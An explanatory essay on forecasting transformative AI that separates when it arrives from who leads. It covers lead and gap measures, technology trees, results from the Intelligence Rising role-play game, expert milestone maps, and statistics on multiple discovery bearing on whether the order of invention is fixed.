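# Forecasting transformative AI as a technology race: how fast it comes and who leads

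## What the forecasts try to predict

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters try to predict when it will arrive and which company or country will be ahead when it does. These are separate questions, and a good answer to one can be useless for the other, although talk of "winning the AI race" treats them as one. To answer them, forecasters have borrowed models from the study of other technologies, including economists' accounts of rival inventors and trend lines like Moore's law, the long and fairly regular rise in the number of transistors on a chip.

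A forecast can predict when a milestone will be reached without predicting who will reach it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from chess. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. It crossed the rating of Garry Kasparov, then the strongest human player, in 1997. IBM's machine beat Kasparov that year, but the graph included no information about IBM and would have been just as accurate if someone else had built the machine.

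Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, is structured the same way. Anthropic expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028 and gives two scenarios for who leads at that point. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in the first scenario and only a few months ahead in the second. Anthropic thinks policy will determine which one happens.

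It can also be easier to guess the winner than the date. In mid-2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch looked at Google's next model, Gemini 4, and asked separately when it would launch and whether it would go to the top of a public ranking. On the ranking there was a record to lean on, since two earlier Gemini models had gone straight to first place on release. On the date there was a string of delays to an intermediate model, and the best FutureSearch could offer was a chance of about 90% that Gemini 4 would be out by the end of 2027, some 17 months away. (A version of Gemini 4 did reach first place, in the autumn of 2026, and soon lost it.)

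When a breakthrough will arrive and who will make it first are separate questions, as a simple example shows. Suppose two invented developers, Alder and Birch, are pursuing the same breakthrough, and each month Alder has a 2% chance of making it and Birch a 1% chance. Together they have about a 3% chance per month, so the average wait is about 33 months, and Alder gets there first two times out of three. If both chances double, the average wait drops to about 17 months, but Alder's odds of winning stay the same. If each has a 1.5% chance instead, the average wait is again about 33 months, but both are equally likely to win. The expected date depends on the sum of the two chances, while the likely winner depends on their ratio. News that chips are getting cheaper for everyone changes the sum but not the ratio.

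Real developers are less independent than Alder and Birch. Anthropic argues, for example, that a close race would push labs to release models sooner and with fewer precautions. If so, the size of the lead affects how fast the whole field moves, and a forecaster cannot treat the two questions completely separately. But it still helps to know which question a piece of evidence bears on.

### What counts as transformative

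Chess players have ratings, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect this is why the chess forecast succeeded where most early AI forecasts did not. The others tried to predict "machine intelligence" in general, which has no agreed measure. Transformative AI also lacks one.

The term "transformative AI" comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The short definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a longer one, which a system can meet in any of three ways. It could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at roughly the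 cost of human workers, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a system able to do any intellectual task a human can. An AI that transformed biology but was bad at everything else could qualify.

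The short definition describes an effect on the world, while most of the longer one describes what AI systems can do. Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other. The abilities could come years before the effect, so a forecast of "transformative AI by 2036" might mean that either the abilities or the effect will arrive by then. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence (2019)*, which compares several definitions, finds it "far from obvious" what it would mean for an advance in AI to bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the short definition misunderstand it.

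Others define transformative AI differently. Anthropic associates it with "a country of geniuses in a data center". *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”* reports that leading labs predict systems matching or exceeding human cognition in virtually all domains may emerge within a decade, and that some company leaders say less than five years. Matching human cognition that broadly is a stricter test than Karnofsky's, since an AI could in principle remake the economy while still failing at many things people do easily. Forecasters who agree about everything else can therefore give dates five years apart because they use different definitions.

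### Pace, lead and capability gap

The frontier is the most capable set of AI systems at a given time. Pace is how fast frontier capability rises, or how soon the field reaches a named milestone. Both are hard to measure directly, so researchers usually use a proxy. *Frontier Lag (2026)*, a study of how academic papers evaluate AI, defines the frontier on any date as the publicly or commercially available model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on it. This definition is practical, but it leaves out systems that labs have not released.

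Two measures describe the distance between a leader and a follower, and people often confuse them. The lead is the time, in months, that the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The capability gap is the difference between the two on a capability scale at one moment.

In the example of Alder and Birch, we can suppose that capability on some index doubles every six months and that Birch follows exactly the same path as Alder, six months late.

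| Month | Alder's score | Birch's score | Capability gap | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6 months |
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 6 months |
| 12 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 6 months |
| 24 | 160 | 80 | 80 | 6 months |

Birch stays the same number of months behind, but the gap in points grows sixteenfold in two years. The gap equals the lead in months multiplied by the leader's average monthly pace over those months, so a constant lead produces a growing gap when the curve gets steeper.

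Conversely, if Birch stayed 5 points behind Alder throughout, its lag in time would shrink. By month 24 Birch would score 155 to Alder's 160, and at the speed both would then be moving, 5 points takes about eight days. Two commentators can therefore use the same data and disagree about whether the follower is keeping up or being left behind, because one measures the gap in points and the other in time.

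The growing gap in the table depends on the index's scale. If the index counted doublings instead of points, Alder would be exactly one doubling ahead in every row. A lead measured in months stays the same however the index is scaled, which is a good reason to prefer it. But months don't measure how much the lead matters, and they can mislead when models come in different sizes. *Frontier Lag* uses index points because two models released in the same month can be far apart in ability.

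A lead can be measured backward (how long ago was Alder where Birch is today?) or forward (how long until Birch is where Alder is today?). The two measures agree in the table, but in practice they can differ a lot. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which presents an economic model of two countries developing AI, distinguishes the backward measure, calendar lag, from catch-up time, which is how many months the leader could halt and still be ahead. In the paper's main example, the follower is six months behind by calendar lag and twelve by catch-up time. The follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn from it and must cover the last stretch mostly through its own research.

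Catch-up time can also change when the capability gap does not. Gan supposes that both countries pause but keep installing chips. The gap stays fixed, but a follower that broke the agreement at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.61 months if it broke the agreement after one year and 5.74 months after two, because it would have more computing power by then. Gan took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they are not measurements of any real country. The logic doesn't depend on the exact values. An estimate of a lead depends partly on the present gap and partly on what the forecaster assumes both sides will do next.

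### Four meanings of "leading"

These forecasts assume we know who is ahead. "Ahead" can mean having the best model the public can use, the best model whether released or not, or the most users, or it can mean reaching some milestone first. In 2026, the leader depended on which definition was used.

The best public model is the easiest kind of lead to check, but even that depends on the choice of tests. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis and passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Earlier, when Artificial Analysis upgraded one test in the index and added another, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53, so for a while there was no single best public model.

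Nobody outside the labs can rank their internal models, because only a few details become public. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest security model, only to approved customers. PYMNTS reported that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used an internal version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

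That proof, on November 20, made Anthropic first to the most famous milestone in mathematics. But Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been first to a stepping stone, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on October 6. OpenAI had also released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier-Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof. Who was first depends on which result counts as the milestone, so a forecaster has to specify the result in advance for the forecast to be scored fairly.

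OpenAI was well ahead in usage. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude 2026* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million users and between 57% and 68% of web traffic to AI chatbots in the spring. It also reported that Claude scored highest on coding tests and, by some accounts, won about 70% of new business deals.

International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes that none of the four labs has defined what winning would mean. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, suggested speaking of "states of the art" in the plural, since the best result on a giant computing cluster and the best result on an ordinary computer are both real and useful for different things.

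Leadership is even harder to define between countries. Anthropic lists four fronts of competition between the United States and China: model capability, domestic adoption, global distribution, and political stability through the economic upheaval. It considers capability the most important, but says China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Whoever is ahead at a given time may also not be the first to reach the final milestone. In one run of Gan's model, the follower cheats during a 36-month pause and overtakes the waiting leader, but the original leader still reaches the final milestone first because its research is much faster once it restarts.

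### Who uses the forecasts, and how forecasters make them

Governments use forecasts of the lead to argue about export controls. Anthropic wants the United States to tighten its limits on selling advanced chips to China, and the argument needs both halves of the forecast: transformative AI is close, so the next couple of years matter, and the leader is undecided, so policy can still affect the result. Take away either half and the case for acting now gets much weaker. The same kind of forecast also turns up in arguments against regulating AI at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)* contends that American resistance to regulation rests on an assumption that a technological lead will last, and disputes the assumption. (Whether leads do last is a matter for measurement.)

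Companies need to estimate their lead to decide how cautious they can be. A lab can spend three months on extra safety tests if it thinks it is a year ahead, but may feel that it can't if it thinks it is three weeks ahead. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the call. International Business Times points out that the call didn't settle whether companies would keep such a commitment when faced with the forecast that an American pause would give a Chinese lab the lead.

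Agreements between countries to slow down demand the most from forecasters, because each side has to know how much time it would have to respond if the other cheated. In Gan's example, a voluntary pause is worth keeping for just under 19 months because the catch-up time shrinks, unless the parties find cheaper ways to monitor each other or do more safety research together.

Forecasters have tried three broad ways of producing these numbers. Some draw a technology tree, a diagram showing which inventions developers must reach before others. A tree may give the order of events without dates, but Brundage thought a plausible order in which tasks become easy to automate would be useful to policymakers on its own. Others, mostly economists, build race models, in which rivals choose how much effort to make or how fast to go, and being first brings a prize. These models address both how fast AI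 advances and who wins. Some critics object that there is no race to model, and even Anthropic, which wants America to stay ahead, says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. A third group calculates progress from its inputs, chiefly chips and research effort, much as the chess forecast extended a line.

One objection to all three is that research can't be forecast this way, because nobody can list the prerequisites of an idea that nobody has had, or say how much computing power it will take to find it. Karnofsky acknowledged this difficulty in 2016, writing that the timing of transformative AI had many of the properties of developments that are "nearly impossible to forecast". He still estimated at least a 10% chance within 20 years, because his organisation had to decide how much priority to give AI.

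## Technology trees as a way to forecast AI

In a technology tree, each invention is a node, with arrows leading into it from its prerequisites. An "and" node needs all of its prerequisites, while an "or" node needs only one. To forecast a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how long each node takes once its prerequisites are met, or how much effort it takes, such as ten researcher-years, which can be converted to a time by assuming a number of researchers. Branches can rejoin, so the structure isn't strictly a tree, but the arrows can't form a loop, because an invention can't be its own prerequisite.

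Technology trees come from strategy games. The British designer Francis Tresham is usually credited with introducing them in the board game *Civilization* (1980), and computer games adopted them in the early 1990s. Players spend research points to unlock one technology after another. In the fourth *Civilization* computer game, reaching the end of the tree takes nearly 60 steps. Players have a big advantage over forecasters because they can see the whole tree on the first turn, including how many research points each technology takes, and they know it shows every possible route.

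Armed forces and engineers draw similar diagrams, called technology roadmaps. The people who write them rarely explain their methods, as Brundage noted in 2015, and often seem to rely on intuition to decide what will arrive in 5, 10 or 15 years. Two roadmaps for the same field may divide it into different parts and measure progress differently. Brundage knew of no detailed, explicit roadmap for AI, although robotics had them. The reliance on intuition matters because, according to earlier research that Brundage summarised, predictions about AI have generally done better when they came from a model. A technology tree models which technologies depend on which, but the estimates of when each will arrive usually still come from intuition.

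### Working out a date

An "and" node is ready once its slowest prerequisite is ready and the node's own development time has then passed. An "or" node is ready as soon as its quickest route is complete. Suppose researchers want to reach a goal, D, through three other inventions.

| Node | Needs | Own time | Ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 2 years | 2 years |
| B | nothing | 3 years | 3 years |
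| C | A and B | 1 year | 4 years |
| D | C | 2 years | 6 years |

C has to wait for B, so it starts after 3 years and finishes after 4, and D arrives in 6 years. A could take a year longer without delaying D. If researchers finish A in one year instead of two, the forecast for D shouldn't change, even if the announcement is exciting. But if they finish B six months early, D should arrive six months early too.

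This assumes that different people work on A and B at the same time. A single team working on one node at a time would need 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 8 years. A second team would reduce that to 6. A third would help only if several teams could finish the same node faster by sharing the work. Doubling the number of researchers in a field may therefore shorten the wait by much less than half.

The 6-year forecast can be wrong in two ways even if the times in the table are the best experts can offer. One is that the forecaster has missed a route. Suppose there is a way to get straight from A to D in 2.5 years, without B or C. D is then an "or" node and arrives after 4.5 years. The forecast is wrong because the tree is missing an arrow, even though the estimates for B and C were right. A missed route can make D arrive earlier than forecast but never later, while a missed prerequisite does the opposite.

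The other problem is that the times are guesses. C needs both A and B to be ready by year 3. If each has an independent 50% chance of being on time, there is only a 25% chance that C can start on time. With five such prerequisites, the chance falls to about 3%. Even with ten prerequisites that are each 90% likely to be on time, the chance that all of them are is only about 35%. So a forecaster who asks experts for a fair guess at each node and then adds them up will tend to get a date that is too early.

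That is true of "and" nodes, but at an "or" node the estimated date is too late, because two independent routes that each have a 50% chance of opening by year 3 give a 75% chance that at least one is open. Delays are also often correlated. If the same chip shortage would delay both A and B, the chance that C starts on time is closer to 50% than to 25%. Whether a tree gives dates that are too early or too late therefore depends on how many alternative routes exist and how correlated the delays are, and a forecaster may know little about either.

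To forecast who leads, the forecaster also has to place each developer on the tree. Suppose Alder has finished B but not A, and Birch has finished A but not B. If they work alone, Alder needs 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 more years to reach D and Birch needs 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, so Alder leads by one year. If they publish their results or steal each other's, both have A and B immediately and reach D in 3 years, so neither leads. Who leads therefore also depends on how easily knowledge spreads, which the tree doesn't show.

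### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the race to advanced AI, has one of the few AI technology trees that people have used many times. Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, had the idea for the game after a three-person role-play in 2017 that "did not end well", according to CSER's page *Intelligence Rising*. The game had no tree for its first two years. Players took on powerful roles and did whatever they could think of, and a facilitator decided the outcome.

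*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the version of the role-play game that added a technology tree. Eight players form four teams representing the US government, the Chinese government, Google's parent company Alphabet, and the Chinese technology company Tencent. Teams have to make progress on earlier technologies in the tree to unlock later ones. Each technology also unlocks products to sell and capabilities to use. Every turn, a team divides a limited stock of AI "talent" between researching new technologies and developing products, in public or in secret. It then rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project.

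*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players, defines success as rolling a 5 or 6 on a six-sided die. In its sample cards, a team that develops a "General Language Model" gains a unit of talent and can then develop a product, which adds to its budget, or "Automated Propaganda", which adds to its soft power. A team wins by safely developing a transformative technology, or by holding a large enough lead in budget or in hard, soft or cyber power for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if someone builds a transformative technology without enough safety work.

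The dice replace the fixed times of the worked example with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If one success were enough to finish a technology, a team with one unit of talent on it would have a 33% chance each round, and a team with three would have a 70% chance. Each round stands for two years, so tripling the talent would roughly halve the average wait, from six years to a little under three. Some technologies also bring more talent, so a team that gets ahead early gets more dice.

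In 2020 the designers moved the game online and reduced the tree to two lanes. One covers language and models of the world. The other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments. Both lanes have four levels. At the fourth, a team can build either a general agent that pursues goals or a comprehensive set of AI services. The designers count both as "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that causes change on the scale of farming or the steam engine. This is about the same threshold as Karnofsky's.

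Avin and colleagues noticed that as the options in the bigger tree multiplied, players chose at random, took the first target that looked good enough, or fixed on one distant technology. The designers partly blamed the rules, but thought real research might have the same problem. The smaller tree is easier to play but less useful for forecasting, because it is closer to two linear sequences and leaves little room for an unexpected route like the one from A to D.

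In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) report on 43 games of this version that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. The 2024 version of the paper lists the first game as one with a student group in Singapore and the last as one with a training course in Britain. Players in the games between those included people from AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses, usually 8 to 12 at a time.

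#### Who led

The game was set up as a race, with rewards for getting ahead, but more than one team often reached the last level on the final turn. The facilitators call this pattern "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Each of these teams then rolled separately to find out whether its system was safe. As with the "and" node, all of them had to succeed, because one failure spoiled the ending for everybody. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, two would both be safe 64% of the time, and three would all be safe only 51% of the time.

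The early leader's extra dice did not decide the game because knowledge spread. In a typical case, several companies started on the final system after a breakthrough became public, either because one team had published it or because the facilitator had introduced it as an independent discovery. Knowledge also spread through theft. The facilitators list the stealing of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or research secrets among the most common events in all the games. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, and a successful theft on the final turn could erase a lead that had taken hours to build.

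The ties are weaker evidence than they look, though. All the teams move at once and each round covers two years, so two teams that tie could be up to about two years apart. With rounds this long, the game can't distinguish a close race from a comfortable win. For example, Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, one with a long American lead and one with a short lead, would both fit inside a single round.

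The losing side's behavior may be the more useful finding. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the front-runner to stop it from reaching the last level. In about a third of the more recent games, computing power was the main motive for China's moves against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Disrupting the chip supply usually slowed AI progress without stopping it. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the final system jointly, but at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually cheated. The facilitators also found that the American companies tended to be ahead when neither government interfered.

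Players were almost never willing to delay the final system. The tree included safety technologies, but a team could build that system without them. Companies heading for the last level put most of their talent into unlocking it, then rushed to fill in the missing safety work. In almost all the games, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy such a system the chance to delay, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team did so over an imminent safety concern. Some players did pause before the last level, and those games often ended better.

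#### How fast it went

The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates because they wanted players to feel that it might go faster than they expected. The choice was also practical, because if transformative AI arrived in 2070, players would have to act out the politics of 2070, and nobody knows what those will be. In 2020 Avin and colleagues listed the faster timeline among the game's limitations, called rapid progress "in no way certain", and said they warned players about it after every game.

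Five years later they wrote that, "to our chagrin", the exaggerated pace had been closer to the truth than their real estimate. They had meant the tree itself to be a fairly accurate picture of the coming decades, and they think it held up surprisingly well through 2024.

If the designers are right, the arrows in their tree were more accurate than the times. That fits what Brundage found in roadmaps, where the dates were the part that rested on intuition. But this is weak evidence, because the designers judged their own tree and don't list dated predictions that someone else could score. The tree also had only two broad lanes, so there was little structure to get wrong. They had chosen the pace that turned out better for teaching, so its success doesn't support their way of choosing it. It is safer to conclude that the estimate they actually believed was too slow.

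#### What the games can't settle

The same three people helped design the game, ran it, and wrote up the results with a fourth author. They acknowledge this, and also that their impressions are not independent, because they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation and had shared lessons with each other for years. They filled in a record of events for only 17 of the 43 games and had to rely on memory for many of the rest.

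The players were also unrepresentative. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and members of that movement tend to worry about AI risk. Most players came from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese officials and companies than Western ones. So the finding that players representing China behaved steadily and took safety seriously may reflect the players' views of China more than how China would act.

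Some of the results also come straight from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and then observed that in most games companies outran governments. They also picked the companies, which were Alphabet and Tencent in the 2020 version. Microsoft and Baidu appeared in later ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that startups, which the game treated only as outside shocks, went on to build some of the best systems. The choice of companies followed the news, and by March 2025, when Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* described a typical session, it included companies like OpenAI and DeepSeek.

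Role-play still has some value for predicting decisions. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices made very poor forecasts when they simply tried to imagine what the parties to a conflict would do. Groups who acted out the roles and dealt with one another did much better. This is a reason to take the thefts, attacks and broken agreements in the game seriously. It doesn't help predict how long a technology takes to invent, which in the game depends on dice and on a pace the designers chose.

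### Maps of milestones

Experts can also draw a technology tree without using it in a game. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a three-step method. The organisers choose an event they care about and ask experts to name the milestones on the way to it. The experts then work out together which milestones depend on which. Finally, everyone looks for the milestones that many others depend on, which Cremer and Whittlestone call "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. An earlier paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), included results from a first trial of the method.

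In the four-node tree with the shortcut added, A is the obvious canary, or early warning sign, for D. Both C and D depend on A directly, and every route to D goes through it. Researchers could now skip B, which set the date in the original tree. Once A arrives, people have about two and a half years to prepare for D.

Cremer and Whittlestone developed the method because they were dissatisfied with surveys, the usual way to forecast AI, in which researchers give dates. The questions are often ambiguous, and the respondents have no training in forecasting. More importantly here, surveys can't explain why experts disagree or what would change their minds. Suppose one expert expects D in 6 years and another in 12. A survey would record only those two numbers. Using a tree, the experts might discover that they disagree only about B, which one thinks will take 3 years and the other 9. They would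 then know what to argue about, and that B's progress after three years would do much to settle the disagreement.

They see the opposite fault in projects that track AI progress on many tests at once, which collect plenty of data on the present but give little thought to which results matter for what comes later. A map of dependencies is meant to connect present results to later progress. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest using it to look for early signs of harm from language models, such as damage to democracy, and for signs of progress towards high-level machine intelligence. One well-known survey defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

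Cremer and Whittlestone argue that canaries exist, since some abilities have clearly opened the way to many others. For example, neural networks with many layers, and an efficient way of training them called stochastic gradient descent, arguably laid the foundation for unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. The example is fair, but it comes from hindsight, and the method needs experts to recognise such milestones beforehand. That the progress was unexpectedly fast suggests that most experts didn't recognise this one. Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype and deliberately leave its details open because they don't think any one approach to forecasting suits every case.

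Without times, an expert-drawn map gives only an order of events, though that can still help a government decide what to monitor. Cremer and Whittlestone mention better performance on economically useful tasks, such as summarising text, as a possible canary. AI models have routinely summarised text for years. A forecaster can mark that milestone as reached, but still can't tell from the map whether the next one is six months or ten years away.

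If the experts add times to the tree, they can calculate a date, but it has all the problems of the worked example. The date is most useful in conditional form. "D will come in 6 years" depends on every node in the tree, whereas "D will come about 3 years after both A and B are finished" depends only on the last two steps, and forecasters can revise it as the earlier steps are finished. Even the conditional forecast depends on the tree being drawn correctly, and the shortcut from A would make it wrong.

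Maps like these are even less useful for predicting who will lead, because they usually don't show developers. A forecaster could add them by marking which milestones each company or country has passed, as in the example of Alder and Birch. But AI research has become much more secretive, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out, and outsiders may not know that a company has passed a milestone until long afterwards. The forecaster would also have to guess how quickly each result will leak or spread.

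Finally, the comparison makes sense only if the rivals share the same technology tree. Game designers can give every team the same tree, but real developers will share one only if this follows from the technology itself. Some people think it does, arguing that nature fixes the order in which inventions can come.

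## The argument that the order of invention is fixed

In *The future of AI is already written* (October 2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that humanity has very little choice about what it invents. The three, who founded Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, expect "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone decides now. On this view, people discover the technology tree and can no more choose its shape than explorers can choose the shape of a coastline.

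The essay ends with a job advertisement, and its authors have an obvious interest in the conclusion. But the argument is much older than their company, and forecasters need to know whether it is right. If it is, all developers face the same technology tree, and which of them is ahead has little effect on when transformative AI arrives.

### The case, premise by premise

Some inventions depend on others. Nobody could build a telescope, for example, before someone had learned to grind lenses. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it only rules out some orders of invention. Barnett and colleagues need the stronger claim that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist, no matter who is around to invent it.

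People who argue that the order of invention is fixed point out that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for smelting aluminum in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

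They also point to civilizations that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, a concept of zero, currency and a tax bureaucracy. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved very similar eyes independently.

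People have turned down some technologies, which is an obvious objection to this argument. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job. Human cloning is harder for them to explain. They say it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. They think attempts to prevent a technology fail when its advantage is large and quick. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Since AI promises an advantage in almost every kind of work, Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to come regardless, and think the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to develop it.

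They do accept that governments may be able to delay such a technology. This concession matters a lot to forecasters, because the theory would fit transformative AI arriving in either 2029 or 2059.

### What a fixed order would mean for forecasts

In the earlier example, Alder and Birch have monthly chances of 2% and 1% of making a breakthrough. If Alder closes, the average wait rises from 33 months to 100, so the timing depends heavily on the leader. If the same combined chance of 3% were spread over 20 equal developers, losing one would raise the average wait only from 33 months to 35. The difference might be smaller still, because the closed developer's staff and customers could move to the others.

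The determinist in effect claims that AI resembles the second case. A forecaster who agreed could ignore most news about individual companies and watch the prerequisites instead. The theory doesn't help predict the leader, since anyone could be ahead on a path that is the same for everyone. It holds for pace only if enough others are ready to make each discovery. Historians can try to count how many there usually are.

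### What multiple discovery shows

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiple discoveries, cases in which two or more people or groups made the same discovery independently. Kelly (2010) quotes them on the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

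The sociologist Robert Merton took up the idea in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The condition about attention is easy to overlook. Governments and companies can't change the fact that telescopes need lenses, but they influence attention whenever they decide which problems to pay people to work on.

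Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's bolder claim from 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley makes a similarly strong claim about technology, reporting that almost all significant new technologies were invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time.

A list of multiples can't establish this, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter therefore checked about 190 inventions from Wikipedia's list of historic inventions, dating from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases, or 55%, someone else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one inventor had succeeded or nearly succeeded, which is a large share but well short of "almost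 all".

#### How chance produces multiples

Even a high rate of multiples would not prove that the order of invention is fixed, because chance alone can produce them. If 1,000 researchers each independently hit on one of 1,000 ripe ideas at random, about 368 ideas would have no discoverer, 368 would have one, and 264 would have two or more.

These figures come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent chance events happen in a fixed period. If an idea has *m* discoverers on average, the probability that exactly *k* people find it is *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!. With *m* = 1, there is about a 37% chance that nobody finds the idea, a 37% chance that one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do.

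| Average discoverers per idea | Nobody finds it | One person does | Two or more do | Multiples as a share of ideas found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

In the first row, nobody found 368 of the ideas, so they would not appear in the records. A historian would see only the 632 discoveries, 42% of them multiples, and might well conclude that ideas are discovered when their time has come.

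A ripe idea has a 95% chance of being found within the period if it has about three discoverers on average, in which case 84% of known discoveries should be multiples. Potter's shares of multiples are 38% and 55%. If a process like this one had produced them, the average would be about 0.9 or 1.4 discoverers, and between a quarter and two-fifths of equally ripe inventions would have had no inventor in the period.

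This estimate is very rough, and the errors go both ways. Researchers usually drop a project when someone else announces the result, so the records miss many people who would have made the same invention. But the 105 cases include Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor that almost certainly could not have been built with the materials of the time. Potter also could not always tell whether an inventor had copied someone.

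The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed the chance model, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested it. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his papers, Simonton reports that in a 1978 study the Poisson distribution predicted almost all the variation in the counts by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that many possible discoveries must fail to happen, so scientific advance is "to a large measure indeterminate". A 1979 study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors gave most support to chance, less to the spirit of the times, and least to individual genius.

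An idea that nobody finds in one period may still be found in the next. If a ripe idea has one discoverer per decade on average, the chance that it is still undiscovered is 37% after 10 years, 14% after 20 and 5% after 30. The chance model is therefore compatible with nearly every discovery being made eventually. That part of the determinist's case holds up best, but multiples do not show that each discovery was bound to come on time.

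They also do not show that the order was fixed. If two ideas become possible at the same time and are equally easy to find, each is equally likely to come first. Ten such ideas could come in more than 3.6 million orders, all consistent with the same tree.

#### Big ideas and small ones

One weakness of the Poisson model is that it treats all ideas as equally attractive. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) re-examined Merton's and Simonton's collections along with a database of protein structures and a set of highly cited papers. In all of them, a few discoveries had far more independent discoverers than a Poisson process would produce. They reject the model, which they attribute to Merton, but keep his conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable.

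That doesn't follow for breakthroughs in general. Suppose half of all ideas have 1.8 discoverers on average and the other half 0.2. The overall average is still one, but the unevenness raises the share of ideas that go unfound from 37% to 49%. Popular ideas are found 83% of the time and neglected ones 18%.

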